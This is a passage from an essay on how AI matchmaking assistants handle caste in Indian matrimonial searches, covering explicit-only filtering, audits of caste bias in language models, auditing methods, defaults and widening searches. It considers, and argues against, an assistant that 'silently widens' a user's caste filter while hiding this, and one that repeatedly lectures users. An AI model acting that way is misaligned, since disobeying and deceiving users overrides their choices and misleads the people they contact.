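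*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, argues that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgements for theirs, however good its intentions. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a model specification that gives similar advice. Under that specification, the model should offer relevant information rather than lecture, point out risks the person may not have considered, and then respect their choice.

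Information about the 300 is relevant to a user who wants as many suitable matches as possible, or who expects people from other castes to turn him down. It is useless to a woman whose family would hurt her for marrying one of them. The assistant usually can't tell these users apart, which is a reason to be brief.

It also matters whether the assistant treats caste like other conditions. If it doesn't mention that the user's choice of city removes 2,000 profiles but does mention that his caste filter removes 820, it is using a fact to express disapproval. A developer could avoid this with a general rule, such as mentioning any condition that removes more than half of the remaining profiles. The caste filter would qualify because it removes 82%, and a narrow age range might too. The view that caste is morally different is defensible, but a developer that singles out caste for that reason should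 say so openly.

Any remark the assistant makes must also be true in what it implies. It can accurately say "300 people say caste does not matter to them", but "300 people would accept you" implies too much, because their families may disagree. The assistant should also avoid saying "You'd be happier with a wider choice", because that is a guess about a stranger's life.

Repeating a remark can turn it into pressure, even if it is true and relevant. A user who searches every week for a year would see it 52 times but learn something only the first time. After that, the remark only makes the caste filter more tiresome to use, which begins to interfere with his choice. This is paternalistic if the aim is to steer him towards a better marriage. The assistant should make the offer once and repeat it only if the number changes a lot.

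Users should also be able to turn off remarks about caste. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), a study of AI replies tailored to the people they answer, recommends letting people opt out of automated interventions. The case for an opt-out is stronger when the user is only looking for a spouse. A woman whose brother reads her chats needs the setting before her first search, because a single offer to show her men of other castes could cause trouble. The assistant could ask everyone at the start, without mentioning caste, whether they want to hear about people their filters exclude.

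### Does a remark reduce complicity?

A remark about caste reduces the assistant's part in caste exclusion only if it leads the user to change the search. Suppose 100 users run the same search, the assistant offers to widen each one, and 15 users accept. Those 15 now see 480 profiles instead of 180. In the other 85 searches, the assistant excludes the same people it would have excluded if it had said nothing.

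If the assistant filters by caste and adds a criticism that nobody acts on, the criticism changes nothing. A man who lends a burglar his ladder while telling him that stealing is wrong has still lent him the ladder. His disapproval does show that he doesn't share the burglar's purpose, which has some weight in Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity. But the developer of a general-purpose assistant rarely shares the user's purpose, with or without such a remark. The remark may even make the developer look worse, because it can't plead ignorance of the injustice after its own assistant has called the filter unjust.

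The developer could reply that the user is wrong but entitled to choose. This position is coherent, and a librarian who hands over a racist pamphlet might say the same. But if a man asks for "any upper caste" and the developer thinks this is wrong enough for the assistant to reproach him, the developer should consider having the assistant not compile the list. If a woman asks for someone from her own small community, the assistant has no good reason to reproach her.

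The people whom the filter excludes never see the remark, so it does nothing for them unless the user acts on it.

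## Is it enough to apply stated filters and never suggest caste?

Explicit-only filtering differs from full compliance mainly when the user doesn't mention caste. In the invented example, such a user gets 480 profiles, 180 from his own caste and the 300 from other castes who would accept him, in an order that doesn't depend on caste. This is hard to achieve because language models and matrimonial sites can bring caste into a search even when the user hasn't asked for it.

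### What the rule allows

An assistant that follows the rule applies any caste filter the user states. It doesn't ask about caste when it first collects the user's preferences or suggest it as a filter later. It doesn't guess anyone's caste from a surname or from the profiles a user has opened, and it leaves caste out of compatibility scores.

Leaving out the 520 people who want their own caste is consistent with the rule, because they have stated filters too.

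The assistant can ask "What else matters to you?" because the user is free to mention caste or leave it out. Asking "Any preference on religion, caste or diet?" breaks the rule against suggesting caste, because it implies that a sensible person would have a view on it. A man who introduces himself as an Iyer engineer has described himself, not the wife he wants, so the assistant should leave the caste filter empty.

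The ban on guessing also limits how the assistant carries out a stated filter. If a user asks for "any upper caste", the assistant can't decide which communities count as upper, so it has to ask him to name them. It can apply "no Scheduled Castes" without asking, because the government publishes the lists. The rule therefore slightly hinders the request for upper castes but not the harsher request to exclude Scheduled Castes. On a site with no caste field, the assistant can't apply any caste filter without guessing, and it should say so.

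Applying stated filters is in tension with never suggesting caste, because a filter works only if profiles record caste, which means somebody has asked for it. A site can ease this tension by making the question optional and withholding the answers from the assistant until a user states a filter.

### Is it worse to propose a caste condition than to apply one?

Suppose two matchmakers visit similar families. One asks, "Which castes will you consider?" The other asks what the family hopes for, and the mother answers, "Someone from our caste, of course." Both matchmakers then look only within the caste, so they exclude the same people. To defend applying stated caste filters but never suggesting them, we have to show that the first matchmaker did something wrong that the second did not.

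One difference is that asking about caste may create the condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55 families in 100 bring up caste themselves, while 75 name a caste when the matchmaker asks. Her question changes nothing for the 55, but for the other 20 it turns something they might never have mentioned into a rule about whom they will meet. The Bengali families whom Banerjee and colleagues interviewed also had preferences they didn't announce. Many would have made an exception to their caste preference for a good enough candidate, but a form that asks for a list of acceptable castes has no place to record that.

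A family with a mild preference about caste can turn down people of other castes one profile at a time, and loses only the time it takes to read about them. Once the preference becomes a filter, the family never finds out for whom it would have made an exception. A defender of asking could argue that the question helped the matchmaker serve the 20 families because they did have a preference, but the matchmaker could have served them without a filter.

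The family also learns from the question that a professional considers it normal to select by caste. An assistant that asks the question could have the same effect on many more people.

A letting agent who never mentions caste, but turns Dalit tenants away whenever a landlord tells him to, can't excuse himself by saying that the landlord brought it up, because the tenants had a claim to fair treatment and he denied it. Nobody has such a claim to a particular marriage partner, so an assistant that applies "only my caste" isn't in the agent's position. But "No Scheduled Castes" is plausibly wrong in itself. If it is, the fact that the user thought of it first makes no difference to the 150 Dalits it hides. The developer is still responsible for carrying out their exclusion, though not for proposing it, and explicit-only filtering is no better than full compliance for that request.

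For most other requests, the rule has very little downside. Users get every filter they ask for, so it is hardly paternalistic. It inconveniences only users who think their preference is too obvious to mention, because they get a list that includes several castes and have to send one more message.

### How five models rated the same people

An assistant that never mentions caste still breaks the rule if caste affects its opinion of a match. The audit by Naik and colleagues is the closest test of this.

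They took 100 men's and 100 women's profiles from Shaadi.com, without names or photographs. They gave each profile every combination of five castes (Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit) and five incomes, ranging from 2–4 lakh rupees a year to 50–75 lakh (a lakh is 100,000), which produced 5,000 profiles. Age, education, profession, city and diet stayed the same. Each model evaluated every profile from the viewpoint of a person of each caste, which made 25,000 evaluations per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen2 1.5B and BharatGPT, an Indian model tuned for the country's languages.

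The prompt gave the model the viewpoint of a 25-year-old man or woman of a named caste "who is open to love but comes from a traditional family". The model then rated the candidate from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability, and replied with only the numbers.

Same-caste matches got the highest ratings, averaging up to about 30% higher than matches across caste. For example, when GPT-5-nano rated social acceptance from a Brahmin man's viewpoint, a Kshatriya woman scored 2.68 points lower than an otherwise identical Brahmin woman, and a Dalit woman scored only another 0.63 points lower. From a Dalit man's viewpoint, a Brahmin woman scored 3.81 points below a Dalit woman, so a model used this way would also steer Dalit users towards their own caste.

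Naik and colleagues then separated the penalty for leaving one's own caste from the penalty for going further away. In simplified form, they split each average rating like this:

r(e, c) = m + s(c) + v(e) + P × same(e, c) + D × |e − c|

Here e is the caste of the judge, the person whose viewpoint the model takes, and c is the candidate's caste, both numbered from 1 (Dalit) to 5 (Brahmin). The overall average is m. The term s(c) is the adjustment for the candidate's caste, whoever is judging, and v(e) is the adjustment for the judge's caste, whoever the candidate is. The function same(e, c) is 1 if the two share a caste and 0 if they don't. P is the premium for a shared caste, and D is the change for each step between the two castes.

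These are the values for social acceptance when a man's viewpoint is used to judge women:

| Model | Same-caste premium (P) | Change per step (D) | Dalit candidates against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +2.40 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.44 | −0.75 | −0.63 |
| Llama 4 | +1.15 | −0.61 | −1.14 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | −0.02 | −0.20 | −0.78 |
| BharatGPT | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.27 |

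With GPT-5-nano, a candidate four steps away loses about 2.40 + 4 × 0.27 = 3.48 points compared with one of the same caste, and most of that loss comes from being from a different caste, however distant. Gemini penalises distance more heavily, and a candidate four steps away loses about 5.44 points, more than half of the range from 1 to 10.

Qwen and BharatGPT did not rate same-caste matches higher. Qwen mostly gave Dalit candidates lower ratings, regardless of the caste of the person whose viewpoint it took. BharatGPT mostly gave everyone lower ratings when it took a Dalit person's viewpoint. That wouldn't change the order of a Dalit user's list, but if the service displayed the scores, every candidate would look like a poor match to her. BharatGPT also rated low earners above high earners, which casts doubt on its ratings. Both models are very small, and Naik and colleagues suggest that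 they may lack the capacity to relate one person's caste to another's.

A preference for nearby castes could reflect similarity without any idea of rank. The researchers checked this by testing all 60 possible orders of five castes, counting each order and its reverse as one. The traditional order fitted best or second best in 25 of 30 combinations of model, gender and rating. When one candidate was above the person judging in that order and another was equally far below, the higher-caste candidate did better in 88 of 120 comparisons.

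Dalits were also rated lower than distance alone would predict. Their ratings were below average in 26 of the 30 combinations, while Brahmins' were above average in only nine, so the models penalised Dalits much more consistently than they favoured Brahmins. GPT-5-nano and Gemini also rated couples higher when the husband was from the higher caste. Classical Brahmanical texts made the same distinction, tolerating a man who married down and condemning a woman who did.

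Income mattered far less. GPT-5-nano took 0.47 points off a groom's social acceptance for having the lowest income instead of the highest. From a Brahmin woman's viewpoint, it took off 2.83 for being a Kshatriya instead of a Brahmin. Nor did a high income soften the caste penalty. Each step of distance cost the best-paid grooms 1.15 points and the worst-paid 0.98, so the penalty was slightly larger for the rich. (Naik and colleagues describe this small difference as running the other way, but their coefficients don't support that.)

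In this respect the models were less flexible than the families in the experiment by Dugar and colleagues, although that study counted replies to advertisements rather than ratings. Still, a service that relied on such ratings could be stricter about caste than its customers.

### When a score works like a filter

A gap of 2 or 3 points can have nearly the same effect as exclusion. Suppose an assistant sorts the 480 profiles in the example by GPT-5-nano's average pattern for social acceptance, from a man's viewpoint. Compared with a woman of the user's caste, a woman of another caste might have the highest income instead of the lowest, have a degree and a job, and be four years younger. These advantages add about 1.14 points, but her caste puts her at least 2.67 points behind, so she would still rank lower.

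Almost all of the 180 women of his own caste would therefore come first. At 20 profiles a page, he wouldn't see many of the other 300 until page ten. Individual ratings vary around the average, so the separation wouldn't be perfect. But in the first three pages he would see much the same people as if he had set a caste filter, even though he never mentioned caste.

The effect of caste on a model's answer also depends on the question. When GPT-5-nano was asked about marital stability rather than social acceptance, its penalty for caste distance was about half as large, and its penalty for the lowest income was more than twice as large. The model gave caste the most weight when the question was about the family and community, and gave money more weight when it was about the couple. A developer who asks a model "Would their families approve?" therefore makes caste more likely to affect the answer,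 even if the question doesn't mention it.

### Telling a model to ignore caste

The operator of a matchmaking service usually can't retrain the model, so the obvious remedy is to give it an instruction. Naik and colleagues repeated the audit on Llama 4 and BharatGPT with an added standing instruction to avoid prejudice about caste, gender, religion or community, to ignore caste labels and other signs of rank, and to make neutral assumptions where information was missing.

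The gap between the average same-caste and cross-caste ratings changed as follows:

| Model | Viewpoint | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Man judging women | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Llama 4 | Woman judging men | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| BharatGPT | Man judging women | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| BharatGPT | Woman judging men | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Llama's gap shrank by about a third, to 1.08 points, which is still three times what Llama originally gave a woman for having a job. Most of the improvement came from a smaller same-caste premium, and ratings still fell as the distance between castes grew. BharatGPT improved a lot in one setting and not at all in the other.

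However, the models had contradictory instructions. The new one told them to ignore caste, while the original prompt still named both people's castes and asked for the view of someone from a traditional family, so it isn't clear what a correct answer would have been. The researchers describe the comparison as descriptive and acknowledge that it can't separate a model's own bias from its attempt to take the viewpoint it was given. The test does show that one sentence about ignoring caste is not a reliable safeguard when the rest of the prompt is full of references to caste.

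A better option for a developer is to leave caste out of the scoring model's input. Naik and colleagues also note that excluding caste from ranking necessarily removes the effect of explicit labels, though names and places can still give caste away. They would go further than explicit-only filtering and also stop caste from being a basis for "exclusionary filtering". Their results are a good reason to keep caste out of scores, but they have less bearing on filters that users state themselves, because no user in the audit stated one.

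### How far the results reach

A model's low rating for social acceptance may accurately predict that a traditional family would object, and predicting prejudice isn't the same as sharing it. But an assistant that sorts profiles by that prediction acts on the prejudice for a user who may not share it, and whose family may not either.

The audit is also weak evidence about the models people use now. The researchers collected the ratings between October 2025 and January 2026 from five models released in 2025 or earlier, three of them small. They did not test a working matchmaking system. The models judged one profile at a time and never searched a database, and five broad groups stood in for the thousands of jatis that families care about. Most importantly, every prompt named the user's caste and described a traditional family, so the audit doesn't show what the models would do for a user who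 mentioned neither.

Another test of caste bias, *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025), covered 14 models and 85 Indian identities, including 24 castes. It used about 20,000 short scenario templates and filled in different identities. In one task, the model read two versions of a scenario, such as a man caught picking a tourist's pocket, and chose the more plausible. In another, it had to decide which of two people was responsible for something when the text gave no clue. The models linked Dalits and other marginalised groups to bad events more often than to good ones. Asking a model to explain its choice didn't always reduce this bias.

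Nawale and colleagues' third task is closer to what a matrimonial assistant does. Two people who differ only in their identity ask for the same advice, and a second model judges which answer is better. The study found that some groups consistently received more detailed, sympathetic and personal advice than others. An assistant could treat users unequally in this way while following every stated filter.

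A model left to choose a caste tends to choose a dominant one. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, without specifying one. Dominant groups appeared in the stories far more often than their share of the population would predict. Asking for "a different story" helped only slightly and inconsistently. Seth and colleagues call the pattern "winner-take-all", because a group that is slightly more common in the training data can take up nearly all of the output.

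GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and writing a story is different from choosing a spouse. But a user might ask an assistant to write a sample profile of his ideal wife, or to pick ten promising people out of hundreds, and the model would then have to make choices he hadn't specified. GPT-5 tends to complete "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", which suggests that such associations persisted after GPT-4.

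### "Good family background"

Users can also bring caste in without naming it. Sen, who did fieldwork in Kolkata from December 2025 to August 2026, traces the phrase "good family background" to the city's colonial past. Reformist gentlemen in nineteenth-century Calcutta promoted companionship in marriage and talked of culture and refinement, but continued to marry within their castes. The city's intellectuals later came to believe that Bengal had risen above the caste politics of the rest of India. In her account, people there stopped mentioning caste without either abolishing or defending it, and matrimonial sites now let upper-caste families look for their own kind without stating a prejudice.

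A rule that depends on what users state is hard to apply where polite people don't mention caste. An assistant there could receive many requests for "a good family" from people who mean caste. If it fills in the caste field, it infers a filter the user didn't state, but if it takes the phrase literally, it doesn't know what to search for.

Sen's short essay draws on her fieldwork but includes no counts, so we can't learn from it how many people use "a good family" as code for caste. Some mothers who ask for a good family surely want educated parents, no debts and nobody who will demand a dowry. An assistant that assumed they meant caste would be guessing, just as it would be if it inferred caste from a surname. It is better to ask the mother, "What would a good family be like, for you?" If she says "educated, and not greedy", the assistant can search for graduate parents and let her judge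 whether they are greedy. If she says "our caste", she has stated a filter. If she says "people like us", the assistant can say that it doesn't know how to search for that and continue with her other conditions.

The assistant should apply the conditions a user states even when they correlate with caste. If a user asks for vegetarian Tamil speakers, the list may include many Brahmins, but the assistant should still run the search because diet and language are what he asked for. It would break the rule against suggesting caste if it chose those conditions itself because he had mentioned that he was an Iyer.

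### What a site learns from clicks

Matrimonial companies increasingly use software to predict what users want. The Walrus' *Can a Machine Find You a Soulmate?* lists predicting partner preferences among the uses of AI in the Indian industry. One common method, collaborative filtering, recommends profiles that people with similar histories have opened. Sen argues that such systems treat similarity as the measure of a good match, so users believe they are choosing freely while the site directs them towards their own caste.

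A matchmaking site could amplify a user's mild preference for his own caste. In the example, 180 of the 480 available people, or 37.5%, belong to the user's caste. Suppose he opens profiles from his own caste twice as readily as others, and the site gives his next list the same mix as the profiles he opened. His caste's share of the list rises to 55% after one round, 71% after two, 83% after three, and 91% after four. He would happily have met people from other castes, but they now make up only 9% of his list.

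Real systems are less crude than this one, and many deliberately add variety. But the calculation requires only that users tend to prefer their own caste and that the site responds to that preference. The first assumption is well supported.

A user's clicks are his own choices, so a site that learns from them may respect his autonomy better than one that ignores them. If he keeps opening profiles of doctors, few people would object to his seeing more doctors. But he may open a profile because he recognises the village, or because his mother is sitting next to him, and neither amounts to an instruction to hide everyone else. He can also see and remove a filter he has set, whereas he may not know that a learned preference exists.

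Even if a site deletes the caste field, surnames, home towns and the habits of similar users can lead the system to the same profiles. The site could move people from other castes up its lists, similar to the reranking step Naik and colleagues recommend to counteract clusters of same-caste matches. But the ranking would then use caste, which explicit-only filtering forbids. A site that wants to keep the rule can let an auditor see caste data while withholding it from the ranking system.

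### A test an auditor could run

The auditor starts with a request that doesn't mention caste, such as "Find me someone aged 28 to 32 in Chennai with a master's degree." She makes three copies of the user's profile that differ only in the caste field. The first lists a Brahmin community, the second lists a Scheduled Caste and the third leaves the field blank. She submits the same request with each copy and compares the first 20 profiles returned. If the assistant follows the rule, the caste field should not affect the results.

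She has to rule out two innocent explanations. Candidates who accept only their own caste will rightly disappear from some of the lists, so she should restrict the test to candidates who have said that caste doesn't matter to them. A language model can also return different lists for the same request, so she should submit each copy more than once. Suppose two lists for the same label share 17 of their 20 profiles on average, while two lists for different labels share 11. The label then accounts for about six of the 20 places. One request could mislead her, but the same result over a few hundred requests would be hard to attribute to chance.

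By counting shared profiles, she can learn that caste affects the results but not how. If the Brahmin copy gets mostly Brahmins and the Dalit copy mostly Dalits, the service is matching people within their castes without being asked. If Dalit candidates are far down every list, it is ranking them below others regardless of the user's caste. She can confirm this by changing the caste label on a single candidate and checking whether that person's score or position changes.

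She should then remove the labels and change only the surname to find out whether the assistant infers caste from names. The scenarios by Nawale and colleagues similarly have a gap that a tester can fill with any identity, so she could generate thousands of requests with little effort. To test for learned preferences, she can give two accounts the same profile and request, use one to open mainly same-caste profiles for a week, and compare what each receives afterwards.

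Researchers and journalists have examined matrimonial sites from outside. *An Algorithmic Audit of Online Matrimonial Platforms in India* (Jain and Seth, 2025) looked for biases in the sites' recommendations. Covai Post's *Shaadi.com under fire for SC discrimination* describes a newspaper's test in which a Brahmin profile received no Scheduled Caste matches until someone changed its preferences. The company denied discriminating. During an outside test on a live site, real families may write to people who don't exist. The company can avoid this by giving the auditor a copy of its database and of the assistant, with messaging switched off.

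## Should the assistant search across castes by default?

Under explicit-only filtering, the assistant ignores caste until the user brings it up. A broader default can also show people of other castes to a user who has asked for his own. He might meet someone he would otherwise have missed, but he might also be annoyed, and the broader search could expose other people to insults and some users to danger. These effects depend largely on how the assistant widens the search.

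### Three ways to widen a search

An assistant with an *open start* shows candidates of all castes until the user narrows the search. If he says "only my caste", he gets only the 180. This usually works much like explicit-only filtering, except when a site has already filled in a caste preference for him, perhaps by copying his own community into the partner field. An explicit-only assistant may mistake that entry for his own wish, while one with an open start ignores it until he asks for a caste filter.

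An assistant that puts *own caste first* lists the 180, then adds the 300 under a heading such as "From other communities". Shaadi.com's "Broader Matches", which fall slightly outside a user's preferences, are similar. This design turns a filter into a ranking. If the user wrote "preferably from my caste", he wanted a ranking. If he wrote "only", the assistant has added people he asked to leave out, but he can see what it did and tell it to stop.

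With *silent widening*, the assistant accepts the caste filter but returns all 480 people in one list called "Your matches". This disobeys the user and deceives him about who is on the list, and he can't reverse a change he doesn't know about. It works only by keeping him ignorant, even if the developer might hope that he will come to like someone before he learns her caste. It also misleads the woman he writes to, since she will think he knew her caste when he wrote. A line in the terms of service saying that results "may include other communities" wouldn't solve this, because he would still misread the list in front of him.

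Silent widening is therefore unacceptable, even if it leads to some happy marriages. The other two designs are worth examining further because an assistant can disclose and reverse them.

### A Brahmin profile on Shaadi.com

In February 2020, the British newspaper The Sunday Times published the test of Shaadi.com that The Covai Post describes. To see any Scheduled Caste matches, the Brahmin user had to change the profile's preferences to include all other castes. Global Dating Insights' *Shaadi.com Accused of Caste Discrimination in Algorithms* reports that users had to make that change by hand.

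Shaadi.com denied any bias. In The Tribune's *Indian matrimonial site under fire in UK over ‘caste-based discrimination’*, a spokesperson calls the site's "community" question "an important proxy to determine lifestyle fitment". The company also said that it did not remove any community from users' preferences and that nothing in the system reduced a community's visibility. Santosh Dass, who chairs the Anti-Caste Discrimination Alliance, called it outrageous to use algorithms to favour some users by caste and said that nobody would do the same with race. (A barrister also questioned whether the practice was legal in Britain.)

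The newspaper and the company could both be right about the software. A program can hide Dalits without a rule against them, even if it applies every user's preferences in the same way. If the site sets a Brahmin user's default preference to Brahmins, the program will hide every Dalit from him until he finds and changes the setting, though he may never have decided to exclude anyone.

The press accounts don't specify which castes the profile's original preferences included. If the site started with only Brahmins, it hid Dalits along with everyone else. Starting with several upper castes would be much worse, because the site would have set its own cutoff for which castes ranked high enough. One profile also doesn't show how many users had the same experience.

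Sites can narrow a search against a user's stated wishes. *Not Just a Preference* (Ma and Gajos, 2022) cites the American dating site Coffee Meets Bagel, which recommended people of a user's own race even when the user had said they had no preference.

It is harder to establish how Shaadi.com behaves now. The Swaddle's *Shaadi.com Removes Skin Tone Search Filter* criticises matrimonial sites for still letting people choose partners by caste and religion. In June 2026, Shaadi.com still advertised search "by community, city or profession" in its app store description. That confirms the option exists, but doesn't show what a new user sees before choosing it. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the newspaper's test.

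### Who gets added to the list?

In the invented example, dropping the caste filter appears to add 820 people. But a marriage needs two willing sides, so the useful results for user i are

M(i) = { j : j meets i's conditions, and i meets j's conditions }

Dropping the user's caste filter changes only his own conditions. The other side's conditions still rule out the 520 who want someone from their own caste:

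| Search | Profiles shown | People who would accept the user |
|---|---|---|
| Own caste only | 180 | 180 |
| All castes, checking only the user's conditions | 1,000 | 480 |
| All castes, checking both sides' conditions | 480 | 480 |

A developer who advertised the wider search as more than five times as large would mislead the user, because the number of people who would accept him grows from 180 to 480, or about 2.7 times. If the user wrote to 20 people chosen at random from the list of 1,000, he could expect ten or eleven to turn him down over caste. Checking both sides' caste filters avoids these problems. It also treats everyone alike, because the assistant respects the filters of the 520 people who exclude him just as it would respect his if he set one.

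Even 480 is an upper limit, because the user must also be willing to consider other castes. If he never would, his pool is still 180, and the extra 300 profiles only waste his time.

The figure of 300 may also be wrong. If the site uses an unticked "Caste No Bar" box, as Shaadi.com did, some of the 520 may have missed it, and a search that follows their answers will hide them from a man they would have liked. How many people this affects depends on how strongly defaults influence choices.

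### How much do defaults matter?

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard estimate of how strongly defaults affect choices. It combines 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared an option people had to choose with the same option selected in advance. Preselecting the option made people more likely to end up with it, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

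Results varied a lot around the average. The default made people clearly more likely to choose the preselected option in 46 sets of results, had no clear effect in ten, and made people less likely to choose it in two. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when people took the default as advice from whoever designed the choice ("endorsement") or as the existing state of affairs ("endowment").

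Later work has questioned how well such methods work in general. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any of them, and defaults are one kind. A large review of nudges published in 2022 found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated that the average fell to 0.04 after correcting for this. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they considered the evidence for that group undecided. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a negative conclusion about another set of interventions in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

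Some nudges may work well even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91% of the estimates in the 2022 review were positive. The correction produces an average near zero partly because it assumes that true effects are spread evenly around their average, which implies that many unpublished nudges backfired. That may be true, but the data would also fit if most nudges did very little and a few worked well. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own studies for publication bias and found no sign that it had inflated the effect of defaults, though they urged caution about that result. A default on a matrimonial site could therefore have a large effect, but we can't estimate its size from these averages.

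Suppose, though, that the 27-point figure did apply to the "Caste No Bar" box. If the site ticked the box for everyone in advance, about 220 more of the 820 would count as open, and the user's pool would rise from 480 to about 700. A site that did this to encourage intercaste marriage would be listing those 220 as willing only because they had left the box alone, and many of them would turn the user down when they learned his caste.

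Asking users with neither answer preselected is more honest than setting a default and may work nearly as well. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a study in which 82% of participants chose to donate their organs when donation was the default and 42% when it was not. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. If caste worked the same way, a neutral question would identify most of the users who are open to other castes but haven't said so, without assuming openness in anyone else. A matrimonial site could include this as an optional question on its form, so the assistant wouldn't have to raise the subject.

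### Would it change who marries whom?

Searching across castes by default could have a large effect on which profiles people look at but a small one on whom they marry. Someone who accepts the default on an organ donation form may never think about it again, but a search default only determines which profiles a user sees first. He still has to open one, write to the person and meet her, and both families have to agree. At each step, he or his parents can go back to looking within their own caste.

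*Marriages Made in Silico* (Karmegam, 2020), a dissertation written with a leading Indian matrimonial platform, found that users who took up the platform's mobile app became more active on the platform but did not generally make more matches. The exceptions were Brahmins and Muslims, two groups with strong preferences for marrying within their community. Making the search easier seems to have helped people who already knew which community they wanted to marry into.

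The endowment effect may also favour marrying within the caste. In The Free Press Journal, the matchmaker Oendrila Kapoor describes caste bias among educated city families as working through avoidance and "this is how it is done". For such families, marrying within the caste is the status quo, whatever the software selects. Starting a search with the user's own caste reinforces that habit, which a site that starts with all castes has to work against.

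Most research on changing such patterns through design concerns race on American dating sites. *Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the features of popular dating and hookup platforms and argued that better design could change troubling patterns of contact without overriding users' authority to decide. In a news release about the paper, Lefkowitz (2018) lists some of its recommendations: let people describe themselves by categories other than race, post messages that encourage inclusion and write matching algorithms that don't discriminate. Hutson told her that "serendipity is lost when people are able to filter other people out". The paper reviews designs and makes an ethical argument, so it can't show how many more mixed couples its proposals would produce.

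*An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph, 2021) simulates the effect of removing a dating site's race filter. The simulation started with 300 artificial daters, added four more each day and ran for 2,000 simulated days. Each dater had a race and several other traits, searched by the trait they cared about most, exchanged messages and either formed a lasting relationship or eventually gave up. In the ordinary version of the site, 10.5% of lasting relationships were interracial. Removing the race filter but keeping the others raised the share to 18.3%.

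However, the total number of lasting relationships fell by almost 20%. For every 100 couples on the ordinary site, the site without a race filter would produce a little over 80, of whom about 15 would be interracial. On these rounded figures, removing the filter would lead to about four more interracial couples and about 24 fewer same-race ones. Many daters wanted to choose by race, and without the filter some gave up before finding a partner.

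Removing the filter is closer to refusing the user's request than to broadening the default search. A milder version of the simulated site kept the race filter but also showed people who had left their race blank. This raised the interracial share by only 3.4 percentage points, and it could reduce the number of users who gave up. An assistant that lists people from the user's own caste first, then others, would widen the search more than that but still let the user narrow it again, so its effects might fall between those of the milder version and those of removing the filter.

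The simulation is an uncertain guide to Indian marriage because its daters had no parents and each belonged to one of only two races. It is still useful in showing that removing the race filter had less effect when race was correlated with other traits that daters could search by. Caste is often correlated with language, diet and surname, so a user who starts with people of all castes may use those traits to narrow the list to much the same people as a caste filter would.

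People can also make biased choices from a mixed list. Ma and Gajos ran an experiment with 1,907 participants on a simulated dating site. With an ordinary swiping design, which puts the photograph first, even participants who said they had no racial preference were biased against Black profiles. The bias fell significantly when participants saw a person's answers to questions they cared about before the name and photograph. Asking participants to reconsider after giving them more information did not help.

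Matrimonial sites often put the caste field right below the name, as The Quint complains. For users who have set no caste condition, an assistant could start each profile with what they asked about, such as work or plans for children, and show surname and caste later. This gives users no false impression about who is on the list, so it isn't silent widening. The assistant would still have to keep caste out of its ranking, since models like those audited by Naik and colleagues could show people of every caste and put Dalits last.

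### The people on the list

The 300 people who agreed to consider a partner from another caste haven't agreed to be shown to families who asked not to see them.

Suppose a Dalit woman is one of the 300, and 1,000 men ask to see only matches from their own caste. Their assistants list those matches first, then add her. Perhaps 950 of the men ignore her, 40 write to her with real interest and ten write to insult her. The numbers are invented, but someone has to decide whether the interest is worth the insults. A developer who considers only the 40 makes that decision for her, and she may disagree with it.

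She should be able to choose whether she appears to people who have asked for their own caste, through a separate setting that is off by default. Ticking the "caste no bar" box does not mean she has agreed to this. If only 100 of the 300 agreed to the extra exposure, the assistant should offer to expand the user's list from 180 to 280, not 480.

Women may be especially reluctant to have their searches widened. Karmegam found that women on the platform he studied received about 40 expressions of interest for every one that men received. A wider default could send women even more, when many already struggle to read the ones they get. The platform also tried two changes meant to reduce this burden, and both improved women's well-being. An assistant that widens a search should at least leave it to the user to contact any of the people it adds.

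Checking both sides' filters protects some candidates from rejection, but families also express caste preferences in profile descriptions, which the filters don't check. An essay in Himal Southasian describes the profile of a 28-year-old woman from an elite Delhi family, which included a caveat meant to deter Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, although her own parents had married across caste. If she put that caveat in her description but left the caste field open, the database would list her as open to any caste, and a Dalit man might discover the caveat only when he read her profile. A language model could read such descriptions first and leave her out of his results.

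A search cannot detect whether people who say caste doesn't matter to them mean it. *Right-Swiping Caste* (Bhattacharya, 2024) describes Saloni, a woman from an Other Backward Class who met a Tamil Brahmin man on a dating app. His profile said he did not believe in caste, but once they were dating, he used casteist slurs whenever he was angry. Her experience is a reason to treat "caste does not matter to me" as an unverified claim, and to give people an easy way to report those who turn out not to mean it.

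### When relatives see the results

A user's relatives may see the list too. According to ThePrint's *Only 54% Indians are now looking to marry within caste, says report*, only 32% of Jeevansathi's users search without wanting their parents involved. In most families, an unexpected profile causes an argument at worst. But a woman whose brother threatens her could be in danger if he sees profiles of 300 men from other castes and thinks she asked for them.

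If the assistant searches across castes by default, she has some protection because she can type "only Reddy grooms" and see nobody else. If it lists her own caste first and other castes after, she loses that protection, because men from other castes appear even when she has asked as clearly as she can. Turning off the extra results afterwards is too late if he is already looking at the screen.

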